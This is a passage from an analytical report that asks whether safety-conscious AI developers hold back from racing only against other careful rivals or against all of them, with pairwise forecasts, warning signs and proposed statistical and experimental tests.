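| Google DeepMind–SpaceXAI | 1.33 | 1.36 | Only Google DeepMind holds back | Both race |
| Google DeepMind–DeepSeek | 1.24 | 1.54 | Only Google DeepMind holds back | Both race |
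| Meta–SpaceXAI | 0.99 | 0.67 | Both race | Both race |
| Meta–DeepSeek | 0.90 | 0.85 | Both race | Both race |
| SpaceXAI–DeepSeek | 0.56 | 0.18 | Both race | Both race |

"Hold back" means more likely to show restraint, and "race" means less likely. The two claims differ only on whether the careful developer will hold back when paired with a careless one. If restraint depends on the whole field, no pair will hold back while any of the six developers remains careless.

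Only the three careful pairs have much restraint to defect from. Meta and DeepSeek would already be racing, since neither has given the other reason to expect restraint.

The forecasts depend heavily on the rule.

| Rule for a careful developer | Careful developers | Pairs the dyadic claim expects to hold | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 1.7 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 3 | 9 |
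| C+ or better, using the grades in the index's table | Anthropic | 0 | 5 |
| C+ or better, using the grades in its text | Anthropic, OpenAI | 1 | 8 |
| D+ or better | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | 6 | 8 |
| Any published safety framework | All except DeepSeek | 10 | 5 |

If Google DeepMind alone stopped being careful, the dyadic forecast would change for its pairs with Anthropic and OpenAI, because neither side would still have a reason to hold back. The monadic forecast would change for all five of Google DeepMind's pairs, since it would now race against everyone. If Meta alone became careful, three more pairs would hold under the dyadic claim, while under the monadic claim Meta would hold back against all five rivals.

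Companies' positions can change within months. In December 2025 Fortune (2025) listed xAI fourth and Meta sixth, and by the summer edition Meta was fourth and xAI seventh. Neither crossed the 1.7 threshold, but Meta is only 0.38 points below it.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

As of December 2026, the monadic and dyadic claims both predict restraint between Anthropic and OpenAI in 2027, provided that the two developers stay careful and no third developer gets well ahead of them. Restraint between them would therefore not help to choose between the claims, but racing would be evidence against both claims or against classifying both developers as careful.

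This pair's joint tests and plans for embedded evaluators give the two companies a head start in checking on each other. The outside auditors both have agreed to hire could also help.

But they are also such close competitors that a few months of secret work could put the follower ahead. OpenAI told the Institute that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. No other developer disclosed this timing, so others may do the same or worse. An evaluator who arrives that late would miss the months when a hidden lead could build up.

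### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic when the company went public on 19 November 2026, according to the prospectus that Lichtenberg cites. The shares carry no votes. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that a contract caps the stake at 15%, and The Next Web notes that Google is not represented on Anthropic's board. Google therefore profits when Anthropic does well but cannot order it to slow down.

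Google's stake in Anthropic gives it only a weak reason to hold back. If its Gemini models won business that reduced Anthropic's value by $100 million, Google would lose $13.4 million on its shares. Google also has reasons to want Anthropic to grow quickly, because it rents computing power to Anthropic and takes a fee when customers buy Claude through its cloud service.

The rent Anthropic owes for computing capacity could make restraint harder. The company has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, or about $1.4 billion a month on average, whether or not it uses the capacity. It has a similar commitment of at least $110 billion to Amazon. Pausing training would not reduce these payments, though Anthropic could use the spare capacity to serve customers or study safety.

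Google can also check on Anthropic more easily than Anthropic can check on Google. Google can presumably see how much of its computing power Anthropic uses, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may learn things about its operations that help their competing products. Anthropic has no similar information about Google, so it would need an outside evaluator to confirm that Google had slowed down.

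If Google and Anthropic both stay careful, the monadic and dyadic claims both predict that they will show restraint towards each other in 2027. Google's stake in Anthropic also gives Google a reason for restraint, so their restraint would not show which explanation is right. It is more useful to compare how Google treats Anthropic and OpenAI, because Google has no comparable stake in OpenAI but, under the dyadic claim, has as much reason to hold back towards it. If Google shared safety findings with Anthropic but refused to share them with OpenAI, ownership would be the better explanation.

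Regulators might object to an agreement on pace between a company and one of its largest shareholders. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden have already questioned Google's relationship with Anthropic on competition grounds. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she led the Federal Trade Commission, said in November that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

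### OpenAI and Meta

The two claims make different predictions about OpenAI for 2027, assuming that it and Meta stay in the classes they were in as of December 2026. The monadic claim predicts that OpenAI will finish its safety tests even when Meta is about to launch a competing model, while the dyadic claim predicts that it will cut them short.

OpenAI could not easily tell if Meta became more careful. The Institute's reviewers found that Meta does not disclose some of its danger thresholds, and the Institute recommended that Meta set up a way to audit its framework. If Meta did reach a C− and OpenAI noticed, the dyadic claim predicts that OpenAI would start to hold back towards Meta, while the monadic claim predicts no change. OpenAI's response to one rival that changes class would be better evidence than a comparison of its conduct towards two rivals, which may differ in many other ways.

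The releases of July 2026 show how hard it is to recognise a race from dates alone. A single newsletter issue, *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), describes new models from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after first limiting it to trusted partners at the US government's request. An observer could take the cluster of launches for a race, or OpenAI's delay for restraint, even though the government had influenced the timing.

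### Anthropic and DeepSeek

Anthropic and DeepSeek have the widest gap in scores of all fifteen pairs. If both keep their December 2026 classes and DeepSeek becomes Anthropic's most important rival, the monadic claim predicts that Anthropic will still hold back in 2027, while the dyadic claim predicts that it will race.

If Anthropic did race DeepSeek, the reason might be that the two companies come from rival countries, rather than DeepSeek's carelessness. In his September essay, Amodei called the Chinese competition "CCP-associated projects", which refers to ties to the Chinese Communist Party more than to safety tests. SpaceXAI is a useful comparison because its safety score is almost as low as DeepSeek's, but it is American. If carelessness is the reason, Anthropic should treat the two alike. Anthropic already does business with SpaceXAI. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* mentions a reported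 contract for computing power between xAI and Anthropic, worth $1.25 billion a month. Renting computers from a rival shows that a low safety score need not prevent cooperation, though it is not restraint from racing.

The French company Mistral, which has the lowest score in the index (0.33), would allow a similar comparison. The reverse comparison is not possible because it requires a careful Chinese company, and no Chinese developer in the index scores above 0.88.

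While American developers lead Chinese ones, Anthropic can slow down somewhat without falling behind DeepSeek, whatever it thinks of DeepSeek. Its present slowdown therefore fits the monadic claim but could also result from that lead. The dyadic claim would gain support if Anthropic sped up when DeepSeek came close but not when Google did.

The index may soon stop covering DeepSeek. The company had no model among the ten most capable when the Institute chose its list in April 2026, but the Institute kept it for one more edition. DeepSeek also did not answer the survey, so its low score partly reflects how little it discloses.

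Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research to show China that it is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that fails, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it can without losing to China. His plan relies on the Chinese government responding to American restraint. It could succeed even if DeepSeek would never hold back on its own, because the government could order it to.

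### Other predictors of restraint

A pair of developers may hold back for reasons other than character. Each predictor below gives a different prediction from the dyadic claim for at least one pair, and those pairs are worth watching.

| Predictor | Pairs it expects to hold | Where it disagrees with the dyadic claim |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in capability | Pairs in which the leader can afford to wait | Anthropic–OpenAI: close competitors should race although both are careful |
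| Ability to check on each other | Pairs with good outside inspection | OpenAI–Meta: should hold if auditors can confirm what both are doing |
| Shared ownership | Anthropic–Google DeepMind | OpenAI–Google DeepMind: ownership gives no reason to hold |
| Same home country | All ten American pairs | Seven American pairs with at least one careless member should hold |
| Similar scores | Pairs with a small gap | SpaceXAI–DeepSeek: should hold although neither is careful |

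Distance is the least certain of these. Close competitors have more to gain from a short sprint, but level firms can also find it easier to move at the same pace, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Experiments give some reason to expect the trailing developer to take more risks.

Home country gives the clearest forecasts. (Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, counts as American here because its parent company is.) Home country and the dyadic claim both predict that all five pairs containing DeepSeek will race and that the three pairs of careful developers will hold, but they disagree about the other seven. If any published framework were enough to count a developer as careful, the two would give the same forecasts for all fifteen pairs, and no evidence from these six developers could distinguish them.

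A change in the law could make all these predictions less important within the United States. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require all developers, careful or careless, to get the regulator's approval before releasing any advanced model.

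### Signs that a pair is about to defect

Some of a company's preparation to race is visible, and the earliest sign may be a change in its written policy, particularly a new exception for competitors shortly before a launch. An observer who waited for Anthropic to break its promise to pause would have seen no breach, because the company withdrew the promise first. A company may have an innocent reason for rewriting a rule, such as a test that no longer works, but the change is more worrying if it removes a delay and puts nothing in its place.

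Loss of access is harder to explain away, for example if a developer misses the deadline for hiring an auditor or an embedded evaluator loses access to training records. Refusing to answer questions is a milder version. xAI did not complete the Institute's survey for the summer 2026 index, for the first time since the first edition, and its rank fell in the same edition. Not answering can itself lower a grade, so the incomplete survey and the lower rank are not two separate signs.

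A company may also be preparing an excuse to defect if its chief executive used to call a rival responsible and starts calling it reckless, though nothing new has come out about the rival's safety work. This sign matters most if the dyadic claim is right.

Staffing and testing give later but firmer evidence. At Anthropic, a warning sign would be engineers returning from security work to product teams before meeting the criteria for going back. At any developer, a shorter interval between the end of training and release would be a warning sign, especially if it shortens only when a competitor is about to launch.

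One sign of defection specific to Google and Anthropic would be Google cutting back Anthropic's supply of chips while expanding its own training. Google would then be using its position as a supplier to get ahead of a company it partly owns. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud providers may put their own computing needs first, or those of competitors they have invested in.

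## How could the two claims be tested on AI developers?

The best natural test is how developers respond to rivals' launches. When a rival releases a strong model, a developer may shorten its safety testing, bring a release forward or weaken a written promise. If the monadic claim is right, careful developers do these things less often than other developers, whoever the rival is. If the dyadic claim is right, this difference appears mainly when the rival is also a careful developer.

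A developer can't set a separate release date for each rival, but its rivals launch at different times, so a researcher can compare what the developer does after each rival's launch.

### What to record

Each row of the data would describe one developer's conduct after one rival's launch. The table suggests three outcomes.

| Outcome | What counts as a reaction | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter testing | The time from the end of training to release is at least a quarter shorter than for the developer's previous flagship | Reports published with each model; outside evaluators' reports |
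| Earlier release | The model comes out at least 14 days before the date the developer last gave | Announcements and archived web pages |
| Weaker promise | A new version of the policy removes a delay, raises a danger threshold or adds an exception for competitors | Archived versions of safety policies |

These thresholds are matters of judgement, so the researcher should publish them, along with the rule for classifying developers, before collecting any data. Otherwise it would be easy to choose a threshold that gives an interesting result. The classification should use only grades published before each launch. It is also worth repeating the analysis with other cut-offs, given what happened to Bremer's monadic finding when Buhaug changed the measure of democracy.

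A developer can bring its launch forward and still finish its tests. The study should therefore measure separately whether a developer hurries its launch and whether, having hurried, it cuts its tests short, as *Assessing the Dyadic Nature of the Democratic Peace, 1918–88* does with crises and violence. A researcher who looked only at hurried launches would miss the restraint of a careful developer that chose not to hurry.

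The coders who judge whether a policy has become weaker should not know which rival has just launched a model. One team could collect the documents and remove dates and company names, and two coders could then judge each change independently. Coders who follow the industry will still recognise some of the documents, and they should note which ones so that the researcher can repeat the analysis without those cases.

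### Choosing the time window

Developers can react quickly, sometimes before a rival has announced anything. Ding cites OpenAI's report that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. A reasonable window for testing and release dates would run from a week before a rival's launch to 30 days after. Written policies usually take longer to change, so they need a window of around 90 days.

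Rivals launch AI models so often that there are hardly any quiet periods to compare with the periods after a launch. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied sales of AI models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. They followed four developers' flagship models and found that each faced between 48 and 74 rival releases of comparable or higher capability during its life, more than one every two weeks. A test of the two claims therefore has to compare launches by careful rivals with launches by careless ones.

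Launches also overlap. In Zhang and colleagues' data, about eleven models in the top tenth for capability appear each year. If they arrive at random, about 40% of these launches will have no other such launch within 30 days, which leaves four or five isolated launches a year. With a 90-day window, the share falls to about 7%, or less than one isolated launch a year. Changes to written policies will therefore be very hard to link to a particular rival.

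### What else could explain a reaction

Several other influences could look like a response to a rival's character:

- **The capability gap.** A developer that has just lost the lead has more reason to hurry, whoever took it. Zhang and colleagues used archived benchmark results to put models from many developers on a common scale, and a similar scale would work here.
- **The developer's own release cycle.** In their model of the market, a company releases a new version once it has accumulated enough improvement to justify the cost. Two companies on similar cycles can launch close together without reacting to each other, so the study needs to record the time since each developer's last release.
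- **Common shocks.** An incident such as the break-in at Hugging Face can slow several developers at once. The researcher should compare reactions within the same quarter, and repeat the analysis without the weeks after a major incident.
- **New laws.** A dated list of legal changes, showing which developers each one covers, would help to separate restraint from compliance.

Even with these controls, the researcher needs to know what the developer had planned. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Shortly afterwards OpenAI expanded a programme, running since February, that gives trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools. The expansion could have been planned before the disclosure, although it looks like a reaction. Ding notes that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's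 disclosure changed OpenAI's release schedule.

### Which results would support each claim

The earlier formula gives both members of a pair the same coefficient. A study of reactions can separate the developer that reacts (i) from the rival that launched (j):

log(rate at which i reacts to j's launch) = a + mCi + rCj + d(Ci × Cj)

As before, C is 1 for a careful developer and 0 for any other. The coefficient m measures the difference between careful and careless developers after a careless rival's launch, and d measures how much that difference changes when the rival is careful. The monadic claim is that m is negative, and the dyadic claim is that m is close to zero and d is negative.

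Some invented rates show the patterns to look for.

| Developer that may react | Rival that launched | Monadic claim | Dyadic claim | Neither claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | Careless | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Careless | Careful | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Careful | Careless | 15% | 30% | 30% |
| Careful | Careful | 15% | 10% | 30% |

In the monadic column, m is ln 0.5, or about −0.69, and d is zero. In the dyadic column, m is zero and d is ln(1/3), or about −1.10. If both coefficients were negative, restraint would be partly monadic and partly dyadic.

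The study also needs to include careless developers. Suppose careful developers announce their launches well in advance, which makes them less alarming to every rival. Careful developers would then react less to careful rivals, which would look like a dyadic effect, but careless developers would do the same. The coefficient r captures this shared difference and keeps it out of d. A positive r would mean that careless developers hurry more after a careful rival's launch than after a careless one's, perhaps to exploit the careful rival's restraint.

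A finding that careful developers react at least as often as careless ones, whichever kind of rival has launched, would be evidence against both claims. In the formula, neither m nor m + d would be negative. The estimates would have to be precise, since a coefficient near zero with a wide margin of error is compatible with a wide range of effects. Even a precise result would not rule out field-wide conditional restraint, because some rivals are still careless.

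### How little six developers can show

The three careful pairs in the earlier forecasts give 24 pair-quarters in two years. Suppose that pairs normally breach restraint in 10% of quarters. Even if careful pairs were no different, the chance of seeing no breach in 24 pair-quarters would be 0.9 to the power of 24, or about 8%. That chance falls below 5% after 29 pair-quarters, which three pairs observed from January 2027 would not reach until the middle of 2029.

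Surgeons have the same difficulty in judging an operation that has not yet gone wrong. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend assuming that after n cases without a complication, where n is more than 30, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n at the 95% confidence level. Three careful pairs that each went three years without a breach would have 36 breach-free quarters between them, and their true rate could still be as high as about 8% per quarter.

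The nine mixed pairs, which are more useful for telling the claims apart, give 72 pair-quarters in two years. At the invented rates used earlier, the expected number of breaches is 3.6 under the monadic claim (5%) and 7.2 under the dyadic claim (10%). A researcher who wanted less than a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting the dyadic rate could reject it only if there were two breaches or fewer. If the monadic rate were true, the researcher would have about a 30% chance of rejecting the dyadic rate. Raising that chance to 80% would take about five years of data.

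A likelihood ratio makes better use of so little data than a pass-or-fail test. Three breaches in 72 pair-quarters would be about five times as likely at the 5% rate as at the 10% rate. Seven breaches would favour the 10% rate by nearly four to one. Either result should change a reasonable person's mind somewhat without settling the matter.

### Pairs that share a developer

These calculations are too optimistic because they treat each pair as independent. If Google DeepMind replaced its leadership and began to race, the change would affect all five of its pairs at once. The three careful pairs are especially interdependent because any two of them share a developer.

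Suppose that a developer that speeds up breaches with all its rivals at once, and that each developer has a 5.1% chance of doing so in any quarter. A pair then has a breach in 10% of quarters, as before. But the chance that all three careful pairs go two years without a breach is 28%, compared with 8% for independent pairs, because only three companies have to hold back. That chance would fall below 5% only after 19 quarters, or nearly five years.

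Political scientists long ignored this problem. In *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (2013), Aronow, Samii and Assenova developed a way to calculate standard errors that allows for correlation between any two pairs that share a member. They applied it to Bruce Russett and John Oneal's data on disputes between 146 states. The standard error for the less democratic state's score was 0.015, compared with 0.005 when they treated every row as independent. The estimated effect, −0.064, was still more than four standard errors from zero.

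Other findings are less robust. In *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations*, Carlson, Incerti and Aronow (2023) reanalysed 22 studies from a leading journal and found that the published standard errors were about half the correct size. About two-thirds of the statistically significant results remained significant after correction.

This correction would not be enough to make a study of six developers reliable. In simulations, Aronow and colleagues found that it worked reliably with roughly 50 to 100 units, meaning states or companies rather than pairs. It also assumes that pairs with no member in common are unrelated. That assumption could fail among developers, since a sprint between Meta and SpaceXAI might make Anthropic and OpenAI hurry too. *Inference in Linear Dyadic Data Models with Network Spillovers* (2022) offers a method that allows for such indirect links.

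Another approach is to model the dependence directly. *Additive and multiplicative effects network models* (2018) describes models that account for each actor's general tendencies and for patterns among third parties. Minhas, Hoff and Ward (2016) recommend them in *Inferential Approaches for Network Analyses* for political data such as conflict between states. With only six developers, though, the results would depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

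Reshuffling is better suited to a small group. If carefulness makes no difference, the three "careful" labels could belong to any three of the six developers. The researcher moves the labels around, recalculates the result for every arrangement, and counts how many give a result at least as strong as the real one. Because the labels move with whole developers, the test accounts for pairs sharing members. *Dyadic Analysis in International Relations* (Erikson, Pinto and Rader, 2014) used tests of this kind to study whether democracies prefer to trade with each other, and concluded that ordinary tests severely overstate the certainty of their results.

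There are only 20 ways to choose three developers from six, and the real arrangement is one of them. Even if the real arrangement gives the strongest result, the p-value is 1/20, so a one-sided test can never go below 0.05. If the rule classified only two developers as careful, there would be 15 arrangements and the lowest possible p-value would be about 0.067. Choosing three from all nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index would give 84 arrangements and a minimum of about 0.012, but the extra three companies probably compete less directly at the frontier. Reshuffling also cannot separate carefulness from anything else the same three developers have in common.

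### An experiment with two kinds of player

An experimenter can create as many pairs as the budget allows. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is a good template, but a new version would have to vary each player's character separately from the opponent's.

The simplest experiment would assign character through payoffs. A computer could randomly give each player the payoffs of either the careful or the less careful developer in the simple game described earlier, and show each player the other's payoffs. But the theory already predicts dyadic restraint with those payoffs, so the experiment would mainly test whether people follow their incentives. It would not show whether careful people exercise dyadic restraint.

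A more informative version would give everybody the same payoffs and measure character separately. A week before the race, each participant could work alone on a task in which going faster earns more money but may wipe out a donation to charity. The experimenter would classify those who protected the donation as careful, pair the participants at random, and tell each one how the opponent had behaved in the task. Because the pairing is random, any effect of the opponent's character would be causal. The effect of a player's own character would be harder to isolate, since careful players may also differ from the rest in age or wealth, for example.

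The main outcome should be each player's first-round choice, made before either has seen the other move. Later choices reflect both the opponent's character and its conduct. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their own estimates of how players respond to the last move are not causal, because each choice depends on everything that came before it. To study later rounds, the experimenter could ask players in advance how they would respond to each possible move by a careful opponent and by a careless one. Players who give the same answers for both are responding only to conduct.

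Two other changes would bring the game closer to the real problem. A disaster should cost both players their earnings, not just the player who took the risk. Some pairs should also play without learning about each other's earlier behaviour. If dyadic restraint depends on recognising a careful rival, it should disappear in those pairs.

The experimenter should register the main comparison in advance, because Fernández Domingos and Han's clearest results came only from later exploration.

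### How many participants it would take

The dyadic claim describes an interaction, in which the effect of a player's own character depends on the opponent's. Interactions are hard to measure, as a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), explains. An experimenter estimates the average effect of being careful by comparing one half of the participants with the other. To estimate the interaction, the experimenter splits them into quarters, calculates the effect of being careful against each kind of opponent, and subtracts one effect from the other. With N participants and a standard deviation of σ, the standard error is 2σ/√N for the average effect and 4σ/√N for the interaction. Because the standard error doubles, detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes four times as many participants.

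The next table applies this to first-round choices, on the assumption that careless players race 60% of the time against anyone and that being careful lowers racing by 20 percentage points on average. About 196 participants are needed for an 80% chance of detecting that average effect.

| Careful players race against careless opponents | Careful players race against careful opponents | Size of the interaction | Participants needed to detect it |
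|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 40 points | 196 |
| 50% | 30% | 20 points | 784 |
| 45% | 35% | 10 points | 3,136 |
| 40% | 40% | None | – |

The top row shows the purely dyadic pattern, which is the easiest to detect because the interaction is twice the size of the average effect. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* includes this pattern in a guide to sample sizes, under the name "fully attenuated". Detecting a mixture of monadic and dyadic restraint takes far more participants. A table in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* shows the same steep rise, from 664 participants to 10,624 as the interaction shrinks from 0.6 to 0.15 standard deviations.

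The 338 players in the original race would have been enough for only the top row. A small study can be worse than none. A study with enough participants for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large, and the interaction estimates that reach statistical significance are, on average, more than three times the true size.

These figures apply to first-round choices, which the two players make independently. Once players respond to each other, a pair no longer counts as two separate observations, and the experiment may need up to twice as many people.

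### What games can show about companies

A game can show whether a mechanism works at all. If players who know their opponent is careful still race just as much, mutual recognition is less likely to restrain companies. If they hold back only when they can see the opponent's record, that is a reason to invest in inspection.

A game cannot show how often Anthropic or OpenAI would defect. Students and online volunteers play for small sums, alone and for a few minutes. A company's decision involves a board, investors, employees and lawyers, and its leaders may have known their rivals for years. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, 44% of the participants were South African and 11% were Polish. That sample is suitable for studying people in general, but it does not resemble the management of a frontier developer. Recruiting people who work at AI companies would help, although they would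 still be playing for themselves.

Language models are cheap to run and easy to make careful or careless, so they are useful for finding faults in a game's design before people play it. But Pham and colleagues found that a change of wording could alter a small model's choices. They replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and presented the same game through several stories. Six of the stories changed the model's behaviour when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe. The model also failed a comprehension test on the game, so its choices are poor evidence of strategy.

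Language models also vary less than people. Pham and colleagues identified eleven common patterns of play over the first five rounds. The human players showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three. A thousand games by one model are therefore more like a thousand games by one person than one game each by a thousand people, and a study that counted them as a thousand participants would greatly overstate the certainty of its results.

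### Questions to settle by the end of 2027

Forecasting questions take less work than either study, and they require supporters of each claim to make predictions in advance. All the questions below close on 31 December 2027. "The careful three" are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and "the others" are Meta, SpaceXAI and DeepSeek. A testing period runs from the end of training to release. The probabilities are rough judgements of how likely a "yes" would be if each claim were true.

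| Question | If the monadic claim is true | If the dyadic claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Will one of the careful three release a flagship within 30 days of a launch by one of the others, after a testing period at least a quarter shorter than for its previous flagship? | 20% | 50% |
| Will one of the careful three do the same within 30 days of a launch by another of the careful three, with no launch by the others in that time? | 15% | 15% |
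| Will Anthropic drop or shorten its 14-day wait before using new frontier models for capabilities research, and give competition from one of the others as a reason? | 10% | 25% |
| Will one of the careful three add or widen a policy exception that applies when a competitor lacks comparable safeguards? | 15% | 35% |
| If Meta scores at least 1.7 in a safety index published by 30 June 2027, will OpenAI test its next flagship for longer than the one before? | 30% | 50% |

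A "yes" to the question about launches within the careful three would count against both claims, or against the classification. The other four questions help to choose between the two claims. For example, a "yes" to the first question is 2.5 times as likely under the dyadic claim as under the monadic one, and a "no" is 1.6 times as likely under the monadic claim.

Several answers together can provide stronger evidence than one. If the answers to the questions about rushed testing after a launch by the others, the 14-day wait and policy exceptions were all "no", the odds would shift towards the monadic claim by a factor of about 2.5. If all three were "yes", they would shift towards the dyadic claim by a factor of nearly 15. Both figures are too high, because the questions involve the same companies and a single change in attitude at Anthropic could decide more than one of them. Anyone who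 disagrees with the probabilities can substitute their own, as long as they do so before the answers are known.

The question about Meta is the most valuable because it follows one rival as it changes class. It is also the most likely to lapse, since Meta may not reach the threshold. The questions about testing periods have a more basic weakness, because developers may never publish the dates needed to answer them.

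### What developers would have to disclose

For each flagship model, a researcher would need:

- the dates on which training ended, staff began using the model, outside testers got access and the model went on sale
- the planned and actual length of each major safety test
- every change to the planned release date, with the reason given at the time
- offers of joint testing that the company made, received or refused
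- the share of computing power that went into research on more capable models

Records of refused offers to run joint tests would show whether a developer runs them only with careful rivals. The tests of the two claims would also need data on computing power, because release dates reveal little about progress inside a company. According to Zhang and colleagues, no developer discloses how much it spends on the versions it sells and how much on the capability it carries into later ones.

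Developers could reasonably object to publishing release plans that their rivals would read. They could instead give a sealed plan to an outside auditor when training begins. Six months after release, the auditor would publish a comparison of the plan with what the developer did. The auditors that six companies have agreed to hire could do this if their contracts allowed it. A company might pad its plan with tests it never meant to run, or behave better because somebody was checking, so the auditor would also need to see the internal schedules engineers used.

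If only the three careful developers disclosed their records, a researcher could see whether they reacted differently to careful and careless rivals, but not whether they were more restrained than other developers. Testing the monadic claim requires the same records from Meta, SpaceXAI and DeepSeek. American law could require Meta and SpaceXAI to disclose them, but disclosure by DeepSeek would probably depend on the Chinese government.
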